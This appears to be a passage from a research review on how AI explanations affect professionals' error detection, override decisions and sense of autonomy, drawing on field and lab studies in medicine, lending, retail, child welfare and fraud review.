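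A system can also reduce the work of finding and combining information. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that 16 clinicians found their work less demanding with an interpretable system than without AI. The drop was statistically significant among the seven junior clinicians, from 51.5 to 45.7 on a 100-point scale, but not among the nine senior clinicians, who spent extra time checking and criticising the system's output. Because the study compared the system with no AI, it does not isolate the effect of the explanations.

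Users may not recognise when they have more information than they need. *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) tested displays that marked parts of an AI's text that might be false. Participants ranked the more detailed displays as more useful, but they were no more accurate when explanations were added to coloured highlights.

### Agreement with prior beliefs

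People may also judge an explanation by whether it matches what they already believe. They accept a matching explanation with little scrutiny, but when it conflicts with their beliefs, they may reject the recommendation or find a way to explain the conflict. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), a system predicted that a person was a professor but highlighted medical words. One participant decided that the person could be a professor of medicine and accepted the prediction.

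Bauer and colleagues ran a second experiment with 153 experts from the German real-estate industry. The experts estimated how much location, a balcony and the local share of Green voters raised or lowered an apartment's price. They gave these estimates again after some had seen a model's predictions explained by feature attributions and others had seen the predictions alone. Their estimates changed by an average of €299 per square metre with explanations and €165 without them.

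The experts moved about 50% further towards explanations that agreed with them on whether a feature raised or lowered the price than towards those that disagreed. When they were highly confident in a belief, explanations that agreed had about three times as much influence as those that disagreed (0.446 against 0.145, where 0 means no influence). The difference was not significant for beliefs they held with low confidence.

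Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. But if experts do not know how good a model is, they have some reason to doubt it when it contradicts something they know well. The experiment measured beliefs about prices, not whether the experts caught the model's errors.

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment linking prior beliefs to real decisions, with 156 counsellors at six job centres in an EU country. A model rated each newly unemployed person's risk of still being out of work a year later, and the counsellors could change the rating. At three of the centres, they also saw the six most important features. The model tended to associate a college degree with higher risk, while the counsellors tended to associate it with lower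 risk.

The researchers later compared the ratings with each person's actual outcome. Among people the model rated as high risk, counsellors who saw an explanation that did not mention a degree were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who saw no explanation. When the explanation did mention a degree, counsellors were about 14 points less accurate than those who saw no explanation in similar cases. Most of this further drop in accuracy came from cases in which counsellors changed the model's rating. Seeing a reason they disagreed with seems to have made their overrides worse.

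This evidence is unusually realistic because the counsellors were dealing with real people and the researchers knew the outcomes. However, the researchers assigned whole job centres to the two conditions, so differences between the centres could account for part of the result. Wan and colleagues also point out that such conflicts could improve decisions when professionals have information the model lacks.

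The explanation also drew counsellors' attention to the degree and perhaps away from other facts, which may have contributed. But this shift in attention alone does not explain why highlighting a feature they disagreed with did so much more harm than highlighting other features. If prior beliefs matter, the same explanation should have opposite effects on two professionals who disagree about the feature it highlights.

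When a professional and a system make the same mistake, an explanation is unlikely to expose it, because the professional has little reason to look for an error. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis before they saw an AI recommendation. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

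### When each cause predicts better error detection

Several causes can affect the same decision. In the bedside X-ray example, the heat map is quick to look at but cannot confirm that the heart is enlarged. It may make the classifier seem competent, it draws attention to the heart and away from the angle of the X-ray beam, and it matches the junior doctor's own impression. All of this makes the doctor more likely to accept the false finding. Other explanations may raise reliance in some ways and lower it in others.

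| Cause | People should catch more errors when | People should catch fewer errors when |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | The task is hard, the explanation is quick to check and a right answer matters to them | Checking takes as much effort as doing the task |
| Verification | The explanation contains something that can confirm or refute the answer | The reasons are plausible but do not settle the question |
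| Signs of competence | The explanation makes the system look unreliable | The explanation looks expert, whatever it contains |
| Changed attention | The explanation points to the error | The error is somewhere else |
| Overload | The explanation is short enough to leave time for the case | The explanation is so complicated that people stop checking |
| Prior beliefs | The explanation conflicts with something the person rightly believes | The person and the system make the same mistake |

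## Do professionals override more when they can see how a system works?

Professionals who can follow a system's reasoning may override it more often, and the extra overrides can make their decisions worse. Both happened in a field experiment at a fashion company. In a lending experiment, by contrast, evaluators who saw the reasons for a recommendation overrode it about as often as those who did not, but chose better cases to override. The effect of showing the reasoning depends largely on whether the professional knows something the system does not.

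### Two models for stocking shops

At Tapestry, the company behind the Coach and Kate Spade brands, employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. Sending too few loses sales, and sending too many leaves goods unsold that another shop could have used. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared how allocators responded to advice from two models. *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* (Brown), an article from MIT's business school, describes both models.

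Half of the decisions came with advice from an interpretable model, a weighted average of sales over the previous three weeks. If a shop sold 10, 10 and then 22 handbags, and the model weighted those weeks at 20%, 30% and 50%, it would recommend 16 handbags (2 + 3 + 11), which an allocator could check with a calculator. The other half of the decisions came with advice from a machine-learning model whose calculation allocators could not follow. It used patterns in 16 weeks of sales and accounted for promotions and holidays.

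Allocators accepted more advice from the opaque model than from the interpretable one when they felt very uncertain about demand. Brown gives no acceptance rates, so the size of this difference is unclear. Where the two models performed equally well, overruling the interpretable one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue. The study is a working paper from October 2022 and does not seem to have appeared in a journal.

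To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of them allocators. When the interpretable model recommended something surprising, allocators tried to work out what had gone wrong. They made up stories that linked its inputs to its output, and often overruled it as a result. In the handbag example, an allocator might decide that a coach party caused last week's jump in sales and send only 11, but could just as easily decide that the bag is becoming fashionable and send 25. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", because people believed they understood the process better than they did.

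Allocators had nothing to troubleshoot in the opaque model. They also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it, which reassured them when they were unsure. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, describes a field study by Liu and colleagues (2023) in which ride-hailing drivers also took cues from their peers. The drivers were less likely to follow a location recommendation when other drivers' actions contradicted it.

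The Tapestry experiment does not isolate the effect of seeing how a model works, because the two models also used different data. An allocator could reasonably prefer the one that used data on promotions and holidays. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to colleagues' involvement combined with nobody being able to examine how the model worked.

A laboratory experiment with lay people separates these factors better. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024), 609 people recruited online ran a simulated bread shop and ordered loaves each day without knowing the demand. Most groups received advice from the same algorithm, with different information about it. People who got only general information took its advice in 45.2% of rounds, about the same as people who learned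 why the algorithm worked as it did (46.5%). People who saw step by step how it calculated an order took its advice in 39.9% of rounds, and people who received both explanations did so in 35.7%. Only the difference between receiving both explanations and receiving neither was clearly significant (p = 0.015).

These refusals were usually mistakes. Only 8.5% of the participants earned more than the algorithm, and following it every time would have raised average profits by about 10%. Altintas and colleagues suggest that seeing the calculation made people think they could do it better themselves. The participants had no experience of the trade, so this can happen even when people have no expertise to be overconfident about.

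### Why more overriding can mean less effective control

When an allocator overrules a model, the shop receives the quantity the allocator chose, so in that sense the allocator has more control. But a higher override rate does not show that the allocator can tell when the model is wrong.

The more accurate a system is, the more selective professionals have to be about overriding it. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A professional overrides six of the ten wrong answers and nine of the 90 right ones. The final score is 87, three lower than the system's own, even though the professional caught 60% of the errors and rejected only 10% of the right answers. To break even, the professional would have to override wrong answers at nine times the rate of right ones.

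One retailer of spare parts supplies nearly half a million different parts, but an average shop can stock only about 25,000, and a model recommends which ones to stock. According to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, managers overrode the recommendations for one category of products about 48% of the time. They made the right choice in 53% of all decisions, either by following the model when this was justified or by overriding it in the right direction.

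Professionals can also act independently of a system because they pay little attention to it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions, where different models can give the same applicant quite different scores. Showing staff a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. This protected applicants from arbitrary differences between models, but it would also have prevented an accurate score from correcting a poor judgment.

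### What a professional needs to know

An override improves a decision when the professional has information the system lacks and that information is strong enough to outweigh the system's advice. The more accurate the system, the stronger the information must be.

For example, a loan officer might use a system whose recommendations to approve a loan are right 90% of the time, so the odds are nine to one that a given approval is right. The officer then visits the business and finds the premises deserted. If officers find this at 50% of the businesses that later default but only 2% of those that repay, it is 25 times as common among the defaulters, which outweighs the nine-to-one odds. The chance that the approval is wrong rises from 10% to about 74%, so the officer should reject the loan.

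Now suppose the officer has only a bad feeling about the owner, and has such feelings about 50% of defaulters and 20% of good borrowers. The feeling carries some information, since it is 2.5 times as common among defaulters as among good borrowers. But it raises the chance that the approval is wrong to only about 22%, so the officer should still approve. In general, if a system is right with probability p, overriding it is justified only when the evidence is more than p/(1 − p) times as likely if the system is wrong as if it is right. This assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same. If a default costs much more than a lost customer, weaker evidence can justify a rejection.

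The evidence must also be something the system has not already used. If the system has already lowered its score because of weak sales, an officer who rejects the loan because of weak sales counts the same fact twice. Treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent is usually called "correlation neglect". The lay investors studied by Bauer and colleagues may have made this mistake with borrowers' competitiveness. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies such problems in a theoretical model of a person who imperfectly combines private information with a system's advice.

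In a study by Wan and colleagues, job-centre counsellors disagreed with their model about what a college degree meant for a jobseeker, and their overrides got worse when an explanation mentioned the degree. Their view of degrees was a general belief rather than private knowledge about a case, and the model already had the degree as an input. A counsellor who knew that a jobseeker had a job offer for next month would have had a much better reason to change the rating.

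Several workplace studies suggest that professionals often do have such knowledge:

- In small-business lending, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more "soft" information, the kind that is hard to put into numbers. They added less when they were mentally tired, averse to algorithms or had interests that differed from the lender's.
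- At an American car-parts chain, Kesavan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people should be able to adjust the forecasts that feed an inventory algorithm. Adjustments raised profits by an average of 4.92%, as *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports. The products that benefited most included those with little sales history, where an algorithm has least to learn from.
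- At Peru's environmental enforcement agency, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly gave analysts lists of cases from either their managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. The algorithm replaced the managers instead of advising them, but the loss suggests that their choices contained something useful that it lacked.

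In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found the same contrast in an experiment with professional radiologists. The radiologists performed better when they had patient information that the AI lacked, but seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average.

### Overriding out of habit at Zara

The fashion retailer Zara gives its managers a price recommendation each week during clearance sales. The system forecasts demand and calculates the prices that should bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. The managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the advice voluntarily.

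Managers who set sale prices for Zara often did not follow the system's recommendations. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that in the winter 2010 sales, managers set the recommended price in 61.0% of cases in countries where Zara owned the shops and in 46.4% where franchises did. Some might have chosen the same price anyway. When managers departed from the advice, they usually charged less. The median recommended price cut was zero, while the median cut managers made was 19.9%.

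Before they had the system, managers cut a price whenever they expected to have stock left at the end of the sale. Suppose a shop has 600 jumpers left, sells 50 a week at €20 each and has eight weeks to go. It would sell 400 and take €8,000. If it could sell all 600 by cutting the price to €12, it would take only €7,200. The shop would earn more by leaving 200 jumpers unsold, but unsold jumpers are easier to notice than lost revenue.

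The overrides followed this old rule. Each additional week that stock was likely to last raised the probability of an override by about 0.9 percentage points. In countries where Zara owned the shops, managers also overrode more when they had more prices to set. They tended to merge price categories, which left them with fewer decisions. Some managers may also have had information about their local market that the system lacked, but stock levels were not private knowledge, since they came from the company's own weekly reports.

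Zara changed the screen twice. In 2011 it began showing managers the measure the system was designed to maximise, which is clearance revenue as a share of the full-price value of the initial stock. This had no significant effect. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure for the same week a year earlier. Franchise managers then followed the advice more often, by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the change among managers of Zara's own shops.

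The second change made the system's goal easier to understand without revealing more about its calculation. It took effect in all countries at the same time, so other differences between franchises and Zara's own shops could explain part of the effect. Adherence to the system's advice rose most (by 15.3 points) among the franchise managers who had followed the least advice before the change, and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed the most. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca consider the change most useful for the reluctant managers, but unusually high or low scores also tend to move back towards the average without any intervention.

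Revenue performance improved between 2010 and 2013 as managers followed the system more. Fewer overrides probably meant better decisions for Zara, because managers had mostly overridden the system to pursue a goal that neither the company nor their bonuses rewarded.

### Correcting faulty scores without an explanation

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, resisted wrong advice without being given any explanation of it. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given most calls a score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records about the family. The score reflects the risk that the child will be the subject of another call or that the authorities will remove the child from home. If the score for the risk of removal is 18 or higher, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide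 against an investigation.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered a fault that made database queries sometimes return zero where a family had a record, so workers saw some scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers had seen with the scores that the tool should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Their decisions had changed markedly after the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it.

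The workers could do this without noticing the fault because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. If a family's record showed several earlier investigations, a worker could see cause for concern even when the tool had counted none. When the displayed score was wrong, this independent evidence moved decisions closer to those the right score would have supported. The advantage might disappear if an agency gave workers only the score, or too little time to read the file.

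Many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study offers limited evidence about large errors. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have calculated, whether or not it matched what later happened to the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore show that workers could compensate for bad data, but not that they could recognise a faulty prediction made from good data.

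An explanation might still have helped the county find the problem sooner, because a score of 7 or 19 alone does not show which record is missing. If the screen had listed "earlier investigations: 0" beside the score, a worker with the family's file open could have reported the mismatch.

### Explanations for lenders and fraud analysts

Two groups of researchers tested explanations on financial decisions made by people who do this work for a living, and reached different conclusions.

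In a field experiment, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave loan evaluators recommendations from a highly accurate algorithm. They varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the main factors behind the recommendations. In all four combinations, the evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either did alone. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, says in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that showing the factors did not substantially increase disagreement but made overrides more selective and more effective.

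Evaluators did best when they overrode recommendations whose reasons seemed to contradict each other. For example, a system might recommend rejecting an applicant while highlighting a long record of repaying loans on time. The recommendation could still be right, but the evaluator would know what to check. The overrides mainly led to approvals for qualified borrowers whom the algorithm would have rejected, without significantly increasing the number of risky approvals. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often.

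In another field experiment, at a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (2025) found in *1 + 1 > 2?* that evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only extensive information about the applicant or only an explanation. When they had both, they significantly reduced the share of loans that ended in default. The explanation seems to have prompted evaluators to reconsider facts they had overlooked and connect them with new ones. This fits the idea of private knowledge, since an explanation can help people find a useful fact only if they have access to it.

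*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) found no measurable benefit from explanations in an experiment with professional fraud analysts. The experiment used past transactions from an online retailer whose model automatically approves low-risk purchases and rejects high-risk ones. Analysts handle the uncertain cases and can approve a purchase, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague.

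The experiment compared seven versions of the analysts' screen, with 500 transactions for each. One showed only the transaction, and another added the model's score. Three others also included a feature attribution, each produced by a different common method. The last two included random or irrelevant explanations, so that the researchers could tell whether any benefit came from an explanation's content or just its presence. They found no evidence that the real explanations added anything useful to the score.

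In an earlier experiment with the same analysts, explanations increased accuracy. But half of the transactions were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those that analysts normally review, and every mistake counted equally, whether the purchase was worth $20 or $2,000. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the normal fraud rate and measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, weighting each mistake by the value of the purchase and the type of error. They found that explanations no longer improved results.

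Only three analysts took part in the earlier experiment, so both results may partly reflect how these particular people work. The analysts could already see the delivery address, the device and the customer's history on their screens, so a feature attribution that pointed to these details may have added little. The model's scores were also inconclusive for all of these cases, which gave the analysts less of a recommendation to override than the loan evaluators had.

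### Does it help to know which inputs the system used?

To judge whether a fact is missing from the system's calculation, a professional needs to know what information the system used. This requires much less than an explanation of the whole calculation.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with online participants who predicted demand for 20 products. Participants tended to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights each time, whether or not they knew something useful that the algorithm didn't.

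Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 umbrellas, and a shop manager predicts 140 but always settles halfway, at 120. If the manager knows of a festival that the algorithm has missed, and 140 is right, the final prediction is 20 too low because the manager relied too much on the algorithm. If the manager has no extra information, and 100 is right, the final prediction is 20 too high because the manager relied too little on it. In the experiment, this habit increased prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

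In a second experiment, people learned which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it calculated its predictions. They became better at judging when to depart from those predictions, and their errors fell by 25%. In a third experiment, people were encouraged to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, which reduced errors by 34%.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes a related change, which is to ask experts how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it does not use, instead of asking for their own forecast. The paper proves that, in its theoretical model, this makes predictions more accurate when people's judgments contain random error. The shop manager would say "add 40 for the festival" without also having to estimate ordinary umbrella sales, which the algorithm probably does better.

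A plain list of inputs may therefore help professionals decide when to override more than a feature attribution, which also shows how much each input counted. A doctor can see from the list that the system had no information about a drug allergy. Given the weights, the doctor may instead dispute how the system used the patient's age, even though the doctor has no private knowledge about that. No experiment described here compares the two directly, and the participants in the demand experiments were not making decisions in their own jobs.

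Even professionals who know what a system leaves out may misjudge how much the omission matters. Tapestry's allocators could see that the interpretable model used only three weeks of sales, so they could have worked out that it ignored promotions and holidays. They had good reason to adjust its advice before a holiday, but their overrides still lowered sales overall. To benefit from knowing what the model ignored, they would also have needed to know how many more handbags a shop sells in a holiday week.

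## Do explanations make professionals feel more or less autonomous?

An explanation can change how a decision feels to a professional even when it does not change the decision. A doctor who reads that a patient's risk of sepsis is high because of a fever, low blood pressure and a recent operation can check these facts and adopt them as her own reasons. But if the system has already found the facts and drawn the conclusion, she may feel she has nothing left to do except agree. She may also feel less responsible. In the experiment by Matschak and colleagues, participants who found a system transparent assigned it more of the responsibility.

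Explanations could make professionals feel more autonomous or less autonomous. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) call these possibilities the enhancement hypothesis and the paradox hypothesis. Few experiments have compared them, and the largest used students.

### Trust and professional identity threat

Professional identity is how people define themselves at work, for example as the person who makes the diagnosis. A system threatens this identity if it seems to reduce a professional's expertise, status or control. Identity threat is a broader concept than low perceived autonomy, but questionnaires on the two overlap. For example, *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues, 2025) measured identity threat partly with the statement that the system "reduces my control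 over clinical decisions".

The 292 participants in Germany were almost all medical students (278), with eight physicians and six nurses. Each read one of eight versions of a scenario about a fictitious system that estimated a hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis within 48 hours. The versions differed in whether the system listed the patient data behind its score, whether it gave detailed treatment advice, and whether it required the user's signature. Participants then rated their trust and the threat on five-point scales.

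Explanations raised trust by about half a point. Their effect on threat is harder to read, because the paper reports two statistical models.

| Path | Explanation and trust only | All three features |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation → trust | +0.465 | +0.508 |
| Trust → threat | −0.156 | −0.138 |
| Explanation → threat, through trust | −0.073 | −0.073 |
| Explanation → threat, directly | +0.138 (p = 0.12) | +0.351 (p = 0.02) |
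| Explanation → threat, in total | +0.065 (p = 0.43) | Not reported |

Explanations were related to perceived threat in two opposing ways. Participants trusted a system with explanations more, and those who trusted it more felt slightly less threatened. But at the same level of trust, participants found a system with explanations more threatening. Ackerhans and colleagues suggest that professionals who can see what a system can do are more likely to expect it to erode their status and autonomy.

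The figure of 0.351 in the paper's abstract is only the direct effect of explanations on threat. It comes from the larger model, which lets the effect of explanations depend on the other two features, so it probably describes a system with neither detailed advice nor a signature. In that system, explanations would have raised threat by about 0.28 points in total. In the simpler model, the direct effect is much smaller and the total effect is indistinguishable from zero, so explanations did not measurably change how threatened participants felt on average. In other versions of the system, explanations must therefore have raised threat less or even lowered it, but with only 24 to 45 people per version, the experiment cannot reliably show which.

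The link between trust and threat may also not be causal, because the researchers measured trust but did not manipulate it. Most participants did not feel very threatened by any version, with an average threat score of 1.91 out of 5. They read about one imaginary patient and had no decision to make.

### What a signature adds

The signature, which acknowledged the risk score and confirmed the planned treatment, raised threat by 0.339 points and barely changed trust (0.024). The reported correlation suggests that the average difference in threat across all eight versions was only about 0.17 points. The larger figure probably applies to systems without an explanation. If so, signing bothered participants mainly when they had no explanation.

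A signature lets managers, insurers and courts later trace a decision to one person. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, 2026) uses a model that divides physician autonomy into seven components, including control over diagnosis and treatment and control over how others evaluate the care. A doctor who has to sign can still choose the treatment but has less control over how others will judge the choice.

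Ackerhans and colleagues recommend that systems avoid asking for signatures where possible and that legal rules settle liability instead. Their experiment gives only limited support for this, because it measured how people felt about signing, not how carefully they checked the score. A signature might encourage a doctor to look again, and patients have an interest in knowing who is responsible. The feeling of threat may also fade. Ackerhans and colleagues cite a study of electronic prescribing in which signatures frustrated health professionals at first but became less of an obstacle over time.

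Accountability can reduce professionals' effective control if it makes disagreeing with the system risky. Participants in the survey *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* warned that physicians might avoid contradicting AI for fear of legal consequences if something went wrong. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a real system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. It labels doctors who prescribe more than it advises as overprescribers, and they can lose their licence or face prosecution. NarxCare also counts painkillers that people bought for their pets. A doctor who knows that a suspicious prescription was for the patient's dog has private information that justifies an override. An explanation that listed the prescription would help the doctor spot the mistake, but it would not reduce the personal risk of overriding the system.

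### Detailed rationales and business students

Margondai and colleagues tested perceived autonomy more directly with 557 undergraduates, most of them business students in their early twenties. The students read ten scenarios about matters such as hiring, budgets and suppliers. Half saw a brief AI recommendation with each scenario, and the other half saw the same recommendation with six to eight bullet points of reasons. After each scenario, they rated seven statements, such as "I would feel this decision is MY decision", from 1 to 5.

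Students who saw detailed rationales reported slightly less autonomy than students who saw brief recommendations (averages of 3.73 and 3.84, standardized difference −0.19). A randomly chosen student from the first group would report less autonomy than one from the second about 55% of the time. The reported standard deviations imply a confidence interval for the difference of about 0.02 to 0.2 points. The difference was in the same direction in all six scenarios that the researchers tested separately, but it was significant in only two. When asked at the end how autonomous they felt working with AI, the two groups gave almost identical answers (3.38 and 3.37).

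The results are not strong enough to support Margondai and colleagues' description of the paradox as robust, or their suggestion that regulators should reconsider uniform transparency rules. The students were imagining how a decision would feel in a job they did not have, so they had little professional judgment for the rationale to displace. A manager who has hired people for twenty years might resent the bullet points more, or might find it easier to disagree with one of them.

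The effect disappeared among students aged 23 to 25, and the paper suggests that this is because experience protects people from it. But the effect was largest among those aged 26 and over (0.142 points), though with only 35 people this could easily be chance. Personality seemed to matter too. Students who scored high on openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity, reported slightly more autonomy with rationales (3.95 against 3.89), and those who scored low reported less (3.64 against 3.80). However, the researchers compared many subgroups, so some differences of this size would probably appear by chance.

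### A theory of autonomy depletion

*The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (Margondai and Mouloua, 2026) offers a theory of why explanations might reduce perceived autonomy. It proposes that an explanation makes people question their own reasoning ("The AI considered factors I didn't"), which takes up working memory, and that when the load exceeds their capacity, they feel less in control and eventually stop engaging with the system.

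The theory treats perceived autonomy as a quantity that fluctuates at random around a trend. The trend depends on the amount of information I that the system shows:

μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²

Here μ₀ is the rate at which autonomy grows without an explanation, while β and γ represent the burden of processing information. If autonomy starts at A₀, its average after time t is A₀ multiplied by e^(μ(I)·t).

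If μ₀ is 0.02 per minute and β and γ are both 0.01, for example, average autonomy rises by 22% over ten minutes without an explanation. It rises by 13% with a short explanation (I = 0.5) and falls by 33% with a long one (I = 2). The turning point is I = 1, where average autonomy stays constant.

Margondai and Mouloua assume that β and γ are positive, so in their model an explanation can never make people feel more autonomous than they would without it. This assumption rules out the enhancement hypothesis. They checked their predictions only with computer simulations, which show what follows from the assumptions but not whether people behave that way.

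An experiment could test the theory by varying how much explanation people see and asking them to rate their sense of control about every 30 seconds. People who see more explanation should report a faster loss of control and give up on the system sooner. Those with a larger working memory, measured beforehand, should last longer. The paper also predicts that differences between people will keep growing, but under its own formula they eventually shrink if autonomy falls fast enough, so a failure of this prediction would not count against the theory.

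A more informative study would vary the length of an explanation separately from how conclusive it is. A long, inconclusive explanation should reduce autonomy more than a short, decisive one if mental load is the cause, but less if people feel less autonomous because the argument leaves them nothing to add. The business students' results are weak evidence against load as the main cause, since rationales reduced autonomy by about the same amount in routine scenarios (0.105 points) as in complex ones (0.090), even though the complex ones should have been more demanding.

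### Taking choices away

A system can also reduce autonomy by limiting what people can do. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) asked 274 online participants to oversee a simulated delivery drone. When the drone ran into a problem such as strong wind or a low battery, they had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions, but participants could select six, four, two or one of them, depending on their group. The AI had greyed out the rest. The action that would save the drone was always available in the first nine rounds.

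Participants who could select only one action saved the most drones, because that action was always right. But they felt less autonomous than every other group, and the gap grew over the ten rounds. They also found the work less meaningful than people with two or six options did, although they were no less motivated. Having any choice at all mattered for felt autonomy, but there was no clear difference between having two, four or six options.

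Among participants who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous made correct decisions more often, by about 5 percentage points for each additional point on the seven-point autonomy scale. This does not show that feeling autonomous improves decisions, because participants learned after every round whether their drone had crashed, and saving one may have made them feel more in charge.

Reducing professionals' autonomy can also improve their work. Grüning, Henkenjohann and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence Autonomy on Physicians Work Outcomes in Healthcare*, varied how much autonomy an explainable AI system had while physicians made diagnoses and wrote reports. A more autonomous system improved their objective performance and made them more willing to use it. This suggests that physicians do not always resist giving up part of a task. But the experiment did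 not vary the system's explanations, so it cannot show whether they made the loss of autonomy easier to accept.

### What practising professionals report

Professionals may feel less threatened than the students in these experiments. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 medical students and 65 clinicians in Germany. The students reported considerably more identity threat from AI (standardized difference 0.69), even though both groups expected AI to change medical practice in similar ways. The difference remained after adjusting for age and experience with AI. Practising clinicians would therefore probably have reported less threat than the students in the sepsis experiment, but an explanation could still change their sense of threat by just as much.

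In a second part of the study, 68 clinicians each read about an AI-supported decision in intensive care, emergency triage or cancer treatment. They tended to agree that understanding the advice should take priority over trusting it (average ratings of 3.57 to 4.00 out of 5, depending on the case) and to disagree that trust should come first (2.42 to 2.65). They were all taking a course in medical teaching, which may attract people who particularly value explanations.

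Grosser reports interviews with seven hospital physicians who had used an AI system that helped them choose antibiotics for sepsis. Most did not expect AI to reduce their clinical autonomy, and only a few thought it important to understand how it reached its conclusions. Some said physicians should keep responsibility for decisions because they are legally accountable. In the sepsis experiment, by contrast, accountability in the form of a signature made participants feel more threatened. One physician said they would doubt their own diagnosis if the AI disagreed, while another said no AI system could match their experience.

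Professionals also care more about autonomy in some tasks than in others. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a survey of 448 software developers, respondents gave AI less autonomy in tasks they identified with more strongly. One developer did not want to hand over coding because solving programming problems was the enjoyable part of the work. An explanation of the AI's code would not give the developer that part back.

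### What autonomy requires besides the feeling

Buijsman and colleagues are concerned with actual autonomy instead of the feeling. They define domain-specific autonomy as the capacity to govern one's own actions within an area of skill, such as diagnosing patients or assessing loans. A radiologist could lose it at work while remaining autonomous in the rest of life. It has two conditions:

- Competence is the ability to make informed judgments in the area. It includes metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking and sense when to doubt it.
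- Authenticity means that the values behind a decision are really the person's own. At a minimum, a person must be able to become aware that their values have changed, because otherwise they cannot judge whether the change fits who they are.

To meet the condition of competence, an explanation must support metacognition by making professionals more doubtful when the system is wrong and more confident when it is right. Buijsman and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that current techniques do not do this, though better ones might. A persuasive rationale for a wrong diagnosis could even reduce a doctor's competence in that case by creating false certainty, and the doctor would feel no loss of autonomy.

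Authenticity requires a different kind of explanation. Suppose a system for allocating hospital beds gives great weight to short stays. A doctor who follows it for years may come to see long stays as a failure without having decided that they are. A statement of what the system was designed to achieve might reveal this influence, even if a list of the factors behind each recommendation did not. The evidence for such shifts comes mostly from outside professional work. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with the help of an AI assistant that was biased for or against it. Their stated opinions moved in the direction of the assistant's bias, which few noticed. In another experiment, people who had classified medical images with help from a biased system kept making its errors after the researchers removed it.

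The authenticity condition faces a difficulty because professional training also changes people's values in ways they may not notice. Medical students absorb attitudes from senior doctors, and few would call the result inauthentic. Buijsman and colleagues require only that the person could in principle become aware of the change. This requirement gives hospitals a reason to discuss a system's priorities openly, but it does not make influence from AI wrong in itself.

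They also accept that giving up some autonomy can be worthwhile. A programmer who loses the ability to write certain code unaided may still achieve more of what they want with an AI assistant. By this standard, the physicians in the experiment by Grüning and colleagues did not necessarily lose anything important when the system took over part of their task. They would lose more if they no longer had the skill to catch the system's errors but were still expected to.

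### Do felt and effective control move together?

Effective control depends on power and knowledge, and people seem to notice quite accurately when they lack power. The drone overseers who could select only one action felt less autonomous, and they were right, because the AI had made the choice for them. Their high accuracy came from the AI, and they would have lost it if that one action had been wrong.

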